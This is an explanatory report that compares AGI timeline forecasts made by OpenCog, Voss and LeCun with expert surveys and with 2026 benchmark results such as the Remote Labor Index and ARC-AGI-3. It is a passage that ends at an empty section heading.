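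In one online discussion at the time, a sceptic objected that AGI within a decade was an extraordinary claim and called for extraordinary evidence. An OpenCog developer replied that publications supported the design with intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, but acknowledged that they did not prove it would work. On whether a team could build it in ten years, he said that it needed no major conceptual breakthrough and that current hardware and software were adequate. He added that nobody could realistically estimate the exact number of years, but that it probably need not take more than 20 with adequate funding.

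Another OpenCog developer denied that the claim was extraordinary, joking that people had been promising human-level intelligence within a decade ever since the field began. A third participant gave the ten-year claim about a 12% chance of being true and called it ambitious but not that extraordinary.

The two-part answer made a better case for the design than for the date. A plausible design with an unknown number of research problems left to solve could take ten, twenty or fifty years to complete, and nothing in the answer favours ten. The argument depended mostly on the claim that no breakthrough was needed, which other specialists disputed.

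### What other specialists expected

The best record of their views comes from the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive.

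Even in this group, the ten-year view was not typical. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Goertzel, who helped run the survey, gave human-level AI an 80% chance by 2019. His forecast assumed extra funding and theirs did not, but this explains little of the gap, since their dates moved by only a few years when the survey asked them to assume a huge increase in funding. Some of the gap might arise because they were forecasting a Turing test pass and he was forecasting human-level AI. Two respondents thought a Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, one because the machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion, and the other because it would have to hide its mental superiority.

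Researchers outside this small field were even more sceptical. Goertzel and his co-authors cite a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

The survey's question about funding concerned $100 billion a year, thousands of times what Goertzel or Arel wanted. Several respondents feared that this much money would turn researchers into administrators and slow the field down, and others expected funders to spend it badly. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also report in *How long until human-level AI?* that the experts were especially doubtful about massive funding for only a few approaches. Several recommended modest grants to a variety of groups instead. A few million dollars a year for OpenCog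 would have fitted that advice quite well.

They disagreed with the developers about what the field lacked. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs, probably from a few dedicated researchers. One said it required "more theoretical study than real investment", and another expected progress to depend on better tools, which would take time to mature even in a crash programme. If they were right, paying 33 people to implement an existing design would not have been enough. Their doubts are also more credible than a rival's would be because, as Goertzel and colleagues note, these researchers stood to gain from extra funding.

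The respondents' views on method were closer to Goertzel's. A strong majority thought that integrating many approaches was more likely to succeed than relying on one. Probability theory was the most popular specific technique, although no technique had more than a few supporters.

### Was the 2040 median too late?

Machines passed a common version of the Turing test well before 2040. Jones and Bergen reported in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 had scored 73%. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how quickly this happened. In Jones and Bergen's earlier work, GPT-4 passed in only 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for human participants.

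The median respondent at AGI-09 gave this a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the probability rose evenly between those years, it would reach 20% by 2025. An event with a 20% chance is mildly surprising, so a single one cannot show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, though it suggests that they were too cautious about conversation.

When some respondents asked which Turing test was meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because a chatbot might game a five-minute one. Jones and Bergen's main result, however, is from five-minute conversations. According to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, models have also passed as human in 15-minute conversations.

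The Finnish games run by Segersven and Henttonen in May 2026 come closer to the one-hour version, since they lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The volunteers were also familiar with chatbots, as 83% of the 66 people who registered used language models. But each participant had to judge while also answering another judge's questions, switching between the roles on one screen, and needed only three rounds of questions before giving a final verdict. An hour of this involves much less questioning than an hour of continuous conversation. A one-hour test in the survey's sense may therefore still be ahead, although the result makes a wait until 2040 look unlikely.

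A machine can pass the Turing test even if its text differs detectably from a person's. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments, each pair with one human and one machine. The original human judges had been right 55% of the time: 69% when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, got 89% right. The conversations contained clear statistical traces of a machine that the human judges could not use. Turing's test relies on human judges, so the machine still passes, but "indistinguishable" here means only that people could not tell the difference.

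The survey respondents were also wrong about the method, at least for this milestone. GPT-4.5 is a large trained network with a page or so of instructions, which is hard to describe as the integrative design that most of them favoured. One respondent did foresee something similar when he said that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

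### How the OpenCog roadmap turned out

In 2011, OpenCog published a schedule that ran to 2023 and placed "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021, after several earlier stages. The table scores four of the schedule's milestones, first for OpenCog and then for other methods.

| Milestone | Did OpenCog reach it? | Did another method? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler-level agent | No, although it produced chatbots and simple virtual agents | In part: language models far exceed a toddler's language, but no system has clearly matched the full range of a toddler's skills | Language by about 2020 |
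| Artificial scientist | No | In part: language models now do original work in mathematics and computing | By 2026 |
| Household robot | No | In part: robots controlled by trained networks do some chores in unfamiliar homes | From about 2025 |
| Full-on human-level AGI | No | Not by 2021, and no system yet meets the HLMI standard | Not yet |

OpenCog reached none of the four. Other methods reached parts of three, mostly after the roadmap's deadline for full human-level AGI.

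The roadmap also had the order of abilities wrong. OpenCog's developers expected to build a system with a toddler's abilities first and then educate it much as parents and teachers educate a child. Trained networks have developed in almost the opposite order. They could write fluent essays before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, and they began working on research mathematics while robots were still learning to fold laundry. The roadmap was based on the idea that general intelligence would develop as it does in humans, and a project that waits for toddler-level ability before attempting a scientist's work will miss any route that skips that stage.

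Matching a two-year-old is harder than it sounds. *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, a 2008 conference paper by Mueller, lists what children can typically do at 24 months. They use at least 50 words, make sentences of two or three words and answer questions. They also find hidden objects, climb, fold paper, catch a ball and solve simple problems with tools. A language model easily covers the verbal skills, but the others need perception and movement in an untidy world, where OpenCog had made little progress.

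In February 2019, Goertzel acknowledged that OpenCog had attracted less money and moved more slowly than he had hoped, but he still believed that its basic architecture was sound.

### Was money the problem?

For several years after the forecasts, OpenCog had less funding than Goertzel had asked for. In 2010 he expected funding for a handful of people to work full-time for two years, and this became a project in Hong Kong. A few graduate students at Xiamen University were using OpenCog for robots, and Novamente paid for small improvements that its commercial work required. At Goertzel's US rate of $130,000 a person, five full-time staff would cost $650,000 a year, about an eighth of the $5 million in his plan. Work on that scale was not a fair test of the $25 million forecast.

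Two other episodes make lack of money a weaker explanation. The earlier one was Webmind, a company Goertzel ran in the late 1990s, which had an AGI research team of 45 between 1998 and 2001, larger than the team of 33 he later asked for. He said in 2010 that the work had been valuable, partly because it taught his group what not to do. A well-staffed team had therefore worked on a version of the same design for about three years without producing a system that convinced investors. This does not refute the later plan, because the design was less developed then and three years is at the short end of his estimates.

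The other came in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company led by Goertzel, raised $36 million in less than a minute by selling digital tokens to the public. FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017) reproduces the press release, which put total demand at $361 million. Goertzel, in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The sum was larger than both the $25 million he had wanted for five years of work on an artificial toddler and the $30 million needed for ten years at $3 million a year.

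Not all of the money was for OpenCog, because SingularityNET also had to build and promote its business, a marketplace where companies and developers could buy and sell AI services. By early 2019 its AI team was doing a fair amount of OpenCog development, including work to make the infrastructure handle larger tasks. It is unclear how much of the $36 million went into CogPrime, so the sale shows that Goertzel could raise the necessary sum but not that he ever hired the team he had described.

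In 2018, with this money available, he said that human-level AI was perhaps five to ten years away. The early end of that range passed in 2023, and the late end is 2028. Lack of funding would be a much less convincing excuse if this forecast failed than it would be for the ones he made in 2009.

A shortage of money is also hard to separate from a shortage of results. Goertzel reported that many of the people he had spoken to who were rich enough to fund the whole plan would have done so if they had been confident that it would work. He thought that only a spectacular demonstration would persuade them, an "AGI Sputnik" that would do for AGI what the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. But he needed money to build the demonstration, and this problem could hold up a good design as well as a bad one.

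### Scaling, language and the design itself

In January 2019 Matt Mahoney, a regular on an AGI mailing list, posted an account of what had gone wrong with OpenCog. He thought the problems were largely technical. DeSTIN and the program that evolved small procedures had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. The language component relied on handwritten rules that broke easily, handled ambiguous sentences poorly and could not learn much from ordinary text. CogPrime's shared graph, the Atomspace, worked poorly when spread over many machines. The components were never properly integrated, there was no large store of knowledge to put in the graph, and investors and developers lost interest.

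Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, replied that he and Mahoney were "on the same wavelength". He was answering the post as a whole and did not endorse each point, but as a developer, he had little reason to agree with a damaging account he thought was wrong. Vepstas had compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope.

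If that is right, the premise that existing computers were powerful enough was probably false. Mahoney estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations in a lifetime. A thousand processors that each did a trillion operations a second, a generous estimate for a small project in 2010, would take more than 300 years to perform that many. To finish in one year, the software would have had to use about one three-hundredth as many operations as the brain.

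That may be possible, because a program need not copy the brain's methods. Goertzel replied that Mahoney exaggerated the value of huge amounts of hardware and underestimated what better algorithms could do. Goertzel also expected that once language processing was good enough, AI could learn by reading the web, without anyone typing in its knowledge. This prediction has held up well, but the systems that learned from the web were neural networks trained with enormous computing power, and they did not use OpenCog's rule-based parser.

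Poor scaling and a brittle parser are faults in replaceable components. Goertzel could argue that the design would finally get a fair trial with a better graph store and a language model in place of the old parser. The failure to integrate the components matters more for the theory of cognitive synergy. If CogPrime's methods never worked together on a large scale, OpenCog's record neither supports the theory nor counts much against it.

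Goertzel compared OpenCog with neural networks, which also lacked the funding their inventors wanted in the 1960s and early 1970s. When he taught neural networks in the 1990s, their success still seemed far off, though in hindsight it looks inevitable. The comparison shows that a long delay does not prove a method wrong. But it supports OpenCog less than he suggested, because people remember neural networks for having succeeded, and many other neglected ideas from the 1960s have stayed neglected. It also weakens his forecast, because neural networks had to wait decades for suitable hardware and the ten-year plan assumed that CogPrime would not have to wait.

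Soar's parts do run together as one system, yet Laird acknowledged that even after 40 years of development its agents could not bootstrap themselves to broad competence. So although OpenCog may have failed because it was unfinished, that cannot explain why cognitive architectures in general have fallen short.

### DARPA's cancelled programme

The US military research agency DARPA came close to paying for a larger trial. Its programme on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) began in 2005 with a design phase of about a year. Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* lists teams from 15 universities and companies, including the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon, where Soar and ACT-R are based. DARPA planned a second phase in which teams would build and test more complete models of human cognition within four or five years.

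The people involved disagreed about how far this would go. Randall O'Reilly, who led one of the teams, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". He expected major progress in five to ten years from combining existing models of brain areas, but he called any timetable highly uncertain and said that pessimists would give it hundreds of years. David Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge, was confident of far more human-like models within five years. But he insisted that BICA was not meant to produce a general system and that a computer that genuinely thought like a person was very far off. DARPA's official objective, quoted in the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), fell between these positions: models that would "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". An appendix listed some 400 human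 functions that developers might want to include.

Unlike OpenCog, BICA had a detailed test designed before anyone built the system. Mueller and his colleagues at Klein Associates, a research company, devised a "Cognitive Decathlon" of roughly 20 tasks, with a two-year-old child as the standard. A robot or virtual agent would have to tell whether two objects were the same after one had been rotated, copy movements, learn the names of things and find a red light in a room full of obstacles. In one task it would also have to visit several lights by a short route. People typically find routes about 5% longer than the shortest possible, and the time they need grows only in proportion to the number of stops.

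The rules aimed to make results easier to interpret than those of many architecture demonstrations. A single flexible system had to do all the tasks, and it had to acquire its knowledge by learning, with programmers supplying as little as possible. At first it only had to do the tasks competently, but later it would also have to show the main patterns in human performance. Separate, more complex scenarios would test whether the whole system worked together, and a further assessment would compare its workings with the brain's.

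No one ever took the test. Mueller reports that DARPA did not fund the later phases. The usual explanation is that the agency found them too ambitious, but Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, noted in March 2007 that nobody seemed to know exactly why the programme had ended. Its author thought the reason might have been a budget change unrelated to BICA's merits, unease about giving weapons minds of their own, or a realisation at DARPA of how hard it would be to get from designs to working machines.

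The last possibility would count against Goertzel's forecast that a team of 33 could turn a design into a working system, at toddler level, in about five years. It would mean that a wealthy sponsor had examined the work of several teams and lost confidence that such designs could be made to work. A budget change would not imply this. Without an official reason, BICA's cancellation is poor evidence about the method.

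The same author made a technical criticism that also applies to OpenCog. It is easy to draw a convincing high-level plan of a mind because the difficult problems end up inside boxes labelled, for example, "learning" or "perception". BICA also differed from the Apollo programme, to which some people had compared it, because Apollo's engineers knew what they had to deliver and broadly how to do it, while nobody knew this for human cognition.

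## Who is building cognitive architectures now, and what dates do they give?

Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Yann LeCun each lead a group that is trying to build human-level AI from a designed set of parts. Goertzel expects it around 2029. Voss expects it 18 to 24 months after he hires about 50 more people, and LeCun said in 2024 that his design might need a decade. None of the three based his date on measured progress in his own system. University groups also continue to develop Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures, but many of them want to explain human thought, so they don't need a date.

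### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's group has replaced the original OpenCog with OpenCog Hyperon, which it rewrote almost from scratch. The group kept the core theory of how a mind works and redesigned the software to be easier to use and to run on a larger scale. The old system's shared graph, the Atomspace, scaled poorly. A reply to Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, lists at least two new versions of the Atomspace, one of them distributed, and several interpreters for a new programming language, MeTTa.

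Developers write Hyperon's rules and procedures in MeTTa, and Hyperon can store these programs in the Atomspace alongside its facts. One program can therefore search for another, reason about it and rewrite it. For example, if a household robot's procedure for carrying trays kept failing on stairs, a second procedure could look for the faulty instruction and try a replacement.

The other major change is that language models are now a component. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel's summer 2026 post about AI systems that help build their successors, describes OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. A language model on its own can draw only on its training and the text it is given. OmegaClaw is meant to keep a task's goals, plans, evidence and predictions in the Atomspace. If a user asks it to continue a research task from last month, it can retrieve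 them and apply logic to them before the language model proposes the next step.

In 2023 Goertzel and his co-authors predicted that neither current language models nor "anything centered on these" would reach human level. Yet a language model still controls much of what OmegaClaw does, though developers are moving that control into the Atomspace one step at a time. This makes the method harder to judge, because if an OmegaClaw agent does something impressive, the language model may be mostly responsible. Researchers could check by giving the same tasks to the same model without Hyperon.

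Hyperon is still early software. Goertzel's company, SingularityNET, develops it within the ASI Alliance, a partnership with the technology companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS, which released the first alpha version on 13 November 2025. Goertzel said in the announcement that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but that there was still work to do. The announcement includes no timings to support the claim about speed. On PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, a version of Hyperon from February 2026 is still described as "active pre-alpha", though that wording may be out of date. In 2026 Goertzel was looking for investors and senior staff for a new organisation, OpenBGI, that would bring the technology into wider use.

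### How would Hyperon's developers measure progress?

After the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel's team met to plan how OmegaClaw agents could improve themselves. The agents would take one mechanism from the group's research papers, such as a new way of allocating attention, and add it to the system. They would compare the new version with the old one under the same conditions and keep the mechanism only if it helped. Goertzel noticed that the team did not yet have a set of cognitive tests for this comparison. At that point, the project had no benchmark results for general intelligence to publish.

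The planned tests include a maze, a simulated robot garden, software repair, mathematical proof and a virtual laboratory. Some are designed to show why an agent fails. If an agent gets lost in the maze, for example, researchers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, its own map was the problem. If it is still lost, its planning is probably at fault.

The plan also includes a direct test of cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that Hyperon's methods achieve more together than separately. To study three mechanisms, the team would compare all eight combinations, from none to all three. For example, the basic system might solve 40% of a set of problems, 45% with logic added, 44% with attention allocation added, and 60% with both. The separate gains would total 9 percentage points and the joint gain would be 20, so 11 points would come from the interaction. Testing every combination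 soon becomes impractical because each extra mechanism doubles the number, and twenty mechanisms would require more than a million versions.

Goertzel still thinks that an unfinished system may show little of what the full design can do, because 20 mechanisms might produce a jump in performance that any 19 of them would not. But he now expects each worthwhile mechanism to improve at least some measurements when the team adds it. This makes the design easier to test before it is complete, and if many mechanisms in a row improved nothing, that would be evidence against the design. Goertzel acknowledges that the mechanisms might not work together, that the agents' programming might stay too unreliable, and that reaching human-level AGI is not guaranteed.

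### Goertzel's dates since 2024

At a conference in Panama in March 2024, Goertzel said that human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. He based this on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, the recent improvement in language models and his group's work on Hyperon. He added that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need something like a quantum computer with a million qubits.

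Goertzel's later statements stay close to those dates. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called human-level AGI during 2026 possible but not probable. In spring 2026, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that it could emerge in as little as 12 to 18 months (2027), but could "easily" take 36 to 48 months (2029 or 2030). When Shapira asked him in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* whether 2029 was still a good estimate, he said it was, and gave 2027 and 2032 as other possibilities.

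Goertzel's range has therefore stayed at about 2027 to 2032 for two years. In 2018 it was 2023 to 2028, so it moved about four years later over the next six years. A date that stays fixed is more informative than one that moves back every year, but unlike in 2009, he has not given probabilities for these later dates. If 2029 passed without AGI, it would therefore be hard to say how wrong he had been.

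Much of the case for 2029 depends little on Hyperon. Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power, concluded that an ordinary computer would roughly match a human brain by 2029, and assumed that software would catch up. Goertzel said that either larger language models or a combination of many methods would fit this forecast, so the forecast is no reason to prefer Goertzel's method.

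Goertzel argues for the method on the grounds that language models can't keep learning. Developers train a model and then freeze it, because training it further on new material can make it lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People keep learning without losing earlier skills such as reading. Goertzel considers the external memories that companies now attach to language models a workaround, useful for products but inadequate for AGI. He wants a system that learns while it is being used and consults a language model for knowledge.

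He also argued in spring 2026 that progress from larger models was flattening. Language models have since done original work in mathematics, which makes it hard to defend the claim of a general plateau, although it doesn't show that they can learn continually.

Shapira also asked Goertzel about his old ten-year forecast. Goertzel replied that the title of his talk had included the words "If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity had not tried until ChatGPT led companies and governments to take AGI seriously. Most of the money they have spent since has gone into systems built around language models, not into designs like his. Goertzel also told Shapira that he thinks his group can reach AGI before the big companies. That prediction is much bolder than his date, and his team does not yet have the tests that could support it.

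### Aigo

Peter Voss, who made a ten-year forecast around 2010, leads Aigo. *The Secret is Out* describes how commercial work diverted his earlier attempt at AGI. Around 2019 his team had a research prototype that he says gave several impressive demonstrations. The company then moved into call-centre software and added many handwritten rules for language and business to make its products reliable. The software has brought in more than $100 million in revenue, but Voss says that by adding the rules the company knowingly entered the "Narrow AI Trap". He returned to AGI in late 2024. His team removed the handwritten rules and specialised code from the commercial system and restored vision and other forms of perception.

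Aigo's design uses one representation for both facts and skills, and a monitoring process controls what the system learns. The system is supposed to check each new piece of information against its existing knowledge and absorb it immediately. If a teacher tells it that whales are mammals, for example, its answers about whales should change at once. It doesn't use backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the connections in a neural network.

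Voss's target is a system that runs and learns on a single off-the-shelf computer. It should be able to learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker can, with no more teaching material, help or time than the worker would need. This standard covers roughly the same desk jobs as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but it concerns the ability to learn them, so a system could meet it without being able to do any of them on its first day.

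The team teaches the system somewhat as people teach a child, starting at about the level of a three-year-old. About half of the 12 staff are what Voss calls AI psychologists, who write the lessons and design the tests. He reports that the system has roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old and that the team is working on the next year of development. Reaching this level took less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud computing for training.

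He gives no scores to support this. He says the team uses its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, but he doesn't name the tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the system has anything like a young child's range or does well mainly on the topics its teachers have covered. Outside examiners could settle this by testing it on unfamiliar material. They would also need to check how efficiently it learns, because language models already far exceed a four-year-old's language and Aigo's main advantage would be needing very little data and computing power. They could teach the same new skill to Aigo's system and to a language model and count the examples each one needed.

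Voss says that with about 50 more people he could reach adult level in 18 to 24 months. He wrote this a little over a year after the project began, so if he had hired them immediately, his estimate would put adult level between about mid-2027 and early 2028. A team of 62 would put in 93 to 124 person-years over that period, at least nine times the effort of the first stage. At the $130,000 per person per year that Goertzel budgeted in 2010, salaries would come to $12–16 million, although pay has risen since then.

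Like Goertzel in 2010, Voss assumes that no fundamental theoretical or technical problems remain and that more staff will solve the engineering ones. If he is wrong, extra people won't bring the date much closer. His forecast, like those from 2009, also depends on someone paying for the staff.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has far more funding. He left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs in Paris. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as its executive chairman. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. That is about 40 times the $25 million that Goertzel wanted in 2010 for an artificial toddler.

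In 2022 LeCun published a design that he hoped would lead to human-level AI. A perception module turns images and other input into an estimate of the current situation, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts the result of each one. A cost module scores the predicted results, giving low scores to those that serve the system's goals. Another module adjusts all the others to suit the task.

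Suppose a robot has to put a full cup on a shelf, and the actor might propose three plans. The world model predicts that sliding the cup quickly will tip it over, lifting it straight up will make it hit the shelf, and lifting it around the edge of the shelf will get it there safely. If the cost module scores these results 9, 6 and 1, the robot begins the third plan because it has the lowest score. It looks again after the first movement and replans if something unexpected has happened. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which LeCun gave this ability to plan as a main reason for building world models.

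The world model doesn't have to predict every detail. If the cup falls, it should predict that the cup will break, but the shape of each piece is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun therefore wants the model to learn a simplified description of the world and make its predictions in those terms.

LeCun's design is a cognitive architecture even though its main parts are trained networks. The designer decides which modules exist, what each one is for and how they exchange information, and this structure stays the same from task to task. Training determines what happens inside the modules, including how they represent a cup or a shelf, whereas in Soar a programmer usually has to supply that description. LeCun's design avoids much of the handwritten knowledge that held back earlier architectures, but it still depends on whether he chose the right parts. If it succeeded, it would support the 2009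 developers' view that a planned structure is valuable, but it would be much weaker evidence for the particular mechanisms of CogPrime or Soar.

The best-known result comes from V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, before LeCun left. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms that used it for planning could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts. The arms were in laboratories that the model had not seen in training, so the trials tested its ability to generalise. However, moving objects is only one part of what a toddler can do, and falls far short of the range of human work.

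LeCun is much more certain that the main alternative will fail than he is about when his own approach will succeed. According to Fortune (2025), he said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and in the talk at Brown he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". Even if he is right, world models may not work. It may also be hard to settle who was right, because companies already combine language models with other software and training methods. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could say that scaling alone had not been enough.

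In October 2024 LeCun said that it would take years, and perhaps a decade, to get every part of the design working, which puts the late end of his range at about 2034. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, he has also indicated that AMI Labs may have no product for around five years. FutureSearch's own median date for a first public release is March 2028, and it gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a serious benchmark by 2028. A product or a benchmark win would fall well short of human-level AI. LeCun's estimate is the least precise and most cautious of the three founders' forecasts, although he has the most money.

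### The academic programmes

Many university researchers, including ACT-R's designers, mainly want to explain human thought, and a better theory of human memory can be valuable even if it never leads to AGI.

Some of the main researchers behind Soar and ACT-R are now extending the Common Model of Cognition, their shared description of what a human-like mind needs. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on AGI, cites two of their proposals. In 2024 Rosenbloom, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues proposed adding emotion through two linked modules, one for emotion and one that assesses the system's own thinking. In 2025 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco addressed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They proposed that working memory should hold descriptions of the system's own abilities and mental processes, so that the system could reason about them as it does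 about anything else. For example, a system might detect that it usually fails at long calculations and use a calculator instead.

These proposals address a gap, since Soar still lacked a sense of self when Laird rated it in 2022. They describe mechanisms but do not forecast when a machine will reach human level, and Laird gave no date for that in his ratings either.

NARS is closer in purpose to Hyperon than to ACT-R. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a systematic review, includes NARS among the many architectures that can represent something about their own thinking. LIDA, from Stan Franklin and colleagues, is based on a theory of consciousness in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner becomes available to the whole system. Under this theory, a sudden smell of smoke should interrupt a conversation and influence memory, planning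 and movement at the same time.

Some researchers in the field think this whole approach is mistaken. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) objects that developers must specify a mind's components and the rules by which they interact, so the result only reproduces the functions the developers thought important. It proposes starting with built-in reflexes and simulating how more advanced abilities develop from them. Aigo's teachers also follow child development, but they start at about age three, after a child has learned to move, handle objects and talk. The newer proposal includes that earlier stage, which may make it more general but leaves it much further from adult abilities.

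### How the groups compare

The results in the table can't be ranked, because each group measured something different.

| Group | Method | Best public result | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog Hyperon (Goertzel) | Several kinds of reasoning and learning that share a graph, with language models as a component | Early software; no benchmark result for general intelligence as of summer 2026 | 2029 or 2030 most likely, with 2027 and 2032 possible |
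| Aigo (Voss) | One system that learns from lessons as it goes, without backpropagation | Voss reports the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, without scores | 18–24 months, if he can add about 50 people |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Trained modules that plan with a world model | Meta's earlier V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts | Years, perhaps a decade, from 2024 |
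| Soar (universities) | Rules, several memories and a fixed decision cycle | An agent learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions | None in Laird's 2022 assessment |
| ACT-R (universities) | Rules and memory with human limits | Predictions had a 0.986 correlation with people's recognition times | None in the Common Model proposals |

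## How close are today's strongest AI systems to human level, and are they cognitive architectures?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each is built around a large language model. The best of them completes about four in ten freelance computer projects as well as a professional, and several learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do. None meets the HLMI standard or the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. A language model on its own is not a cognitive architecture, but the agents developers build from one have many of the same parts as Soar.

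### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid computer work AI agents can do on their own. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the original brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

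In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were elementary. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, for example eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the earlier record. Its results table also gives about 21% for each of two models released in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

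Fable 5.2 still fails nearly six projects in ten, so it is far from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work either, so human level on this index is likely to be below 100%, and the gap is probably a little smaller than it looks. But Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and jobs that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

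### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system can make sense of something new. It consists of 135 simple video games, each played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

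A system's score on each level is the ratio of a typical successful human's moves to its own, squared. If the human needed 10 moves, a system that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

An average person scores well below 100%. The foundation kept a game if at least two of its ten human testers finished it, so "humans can solve every game" doesn't mean most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

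At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. The next models did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the leaderboard on the foundation's *Results* page, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the figures are for games the developers had not seen.

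| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | About 80% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can retain during a game. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses the memory features a developer provides for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

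With those features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. At the model's price, even this performance would not meet the HLMI standard.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize disagreed. It called the result a major milestone but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This difference matters, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games but succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects.

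### What is still weak

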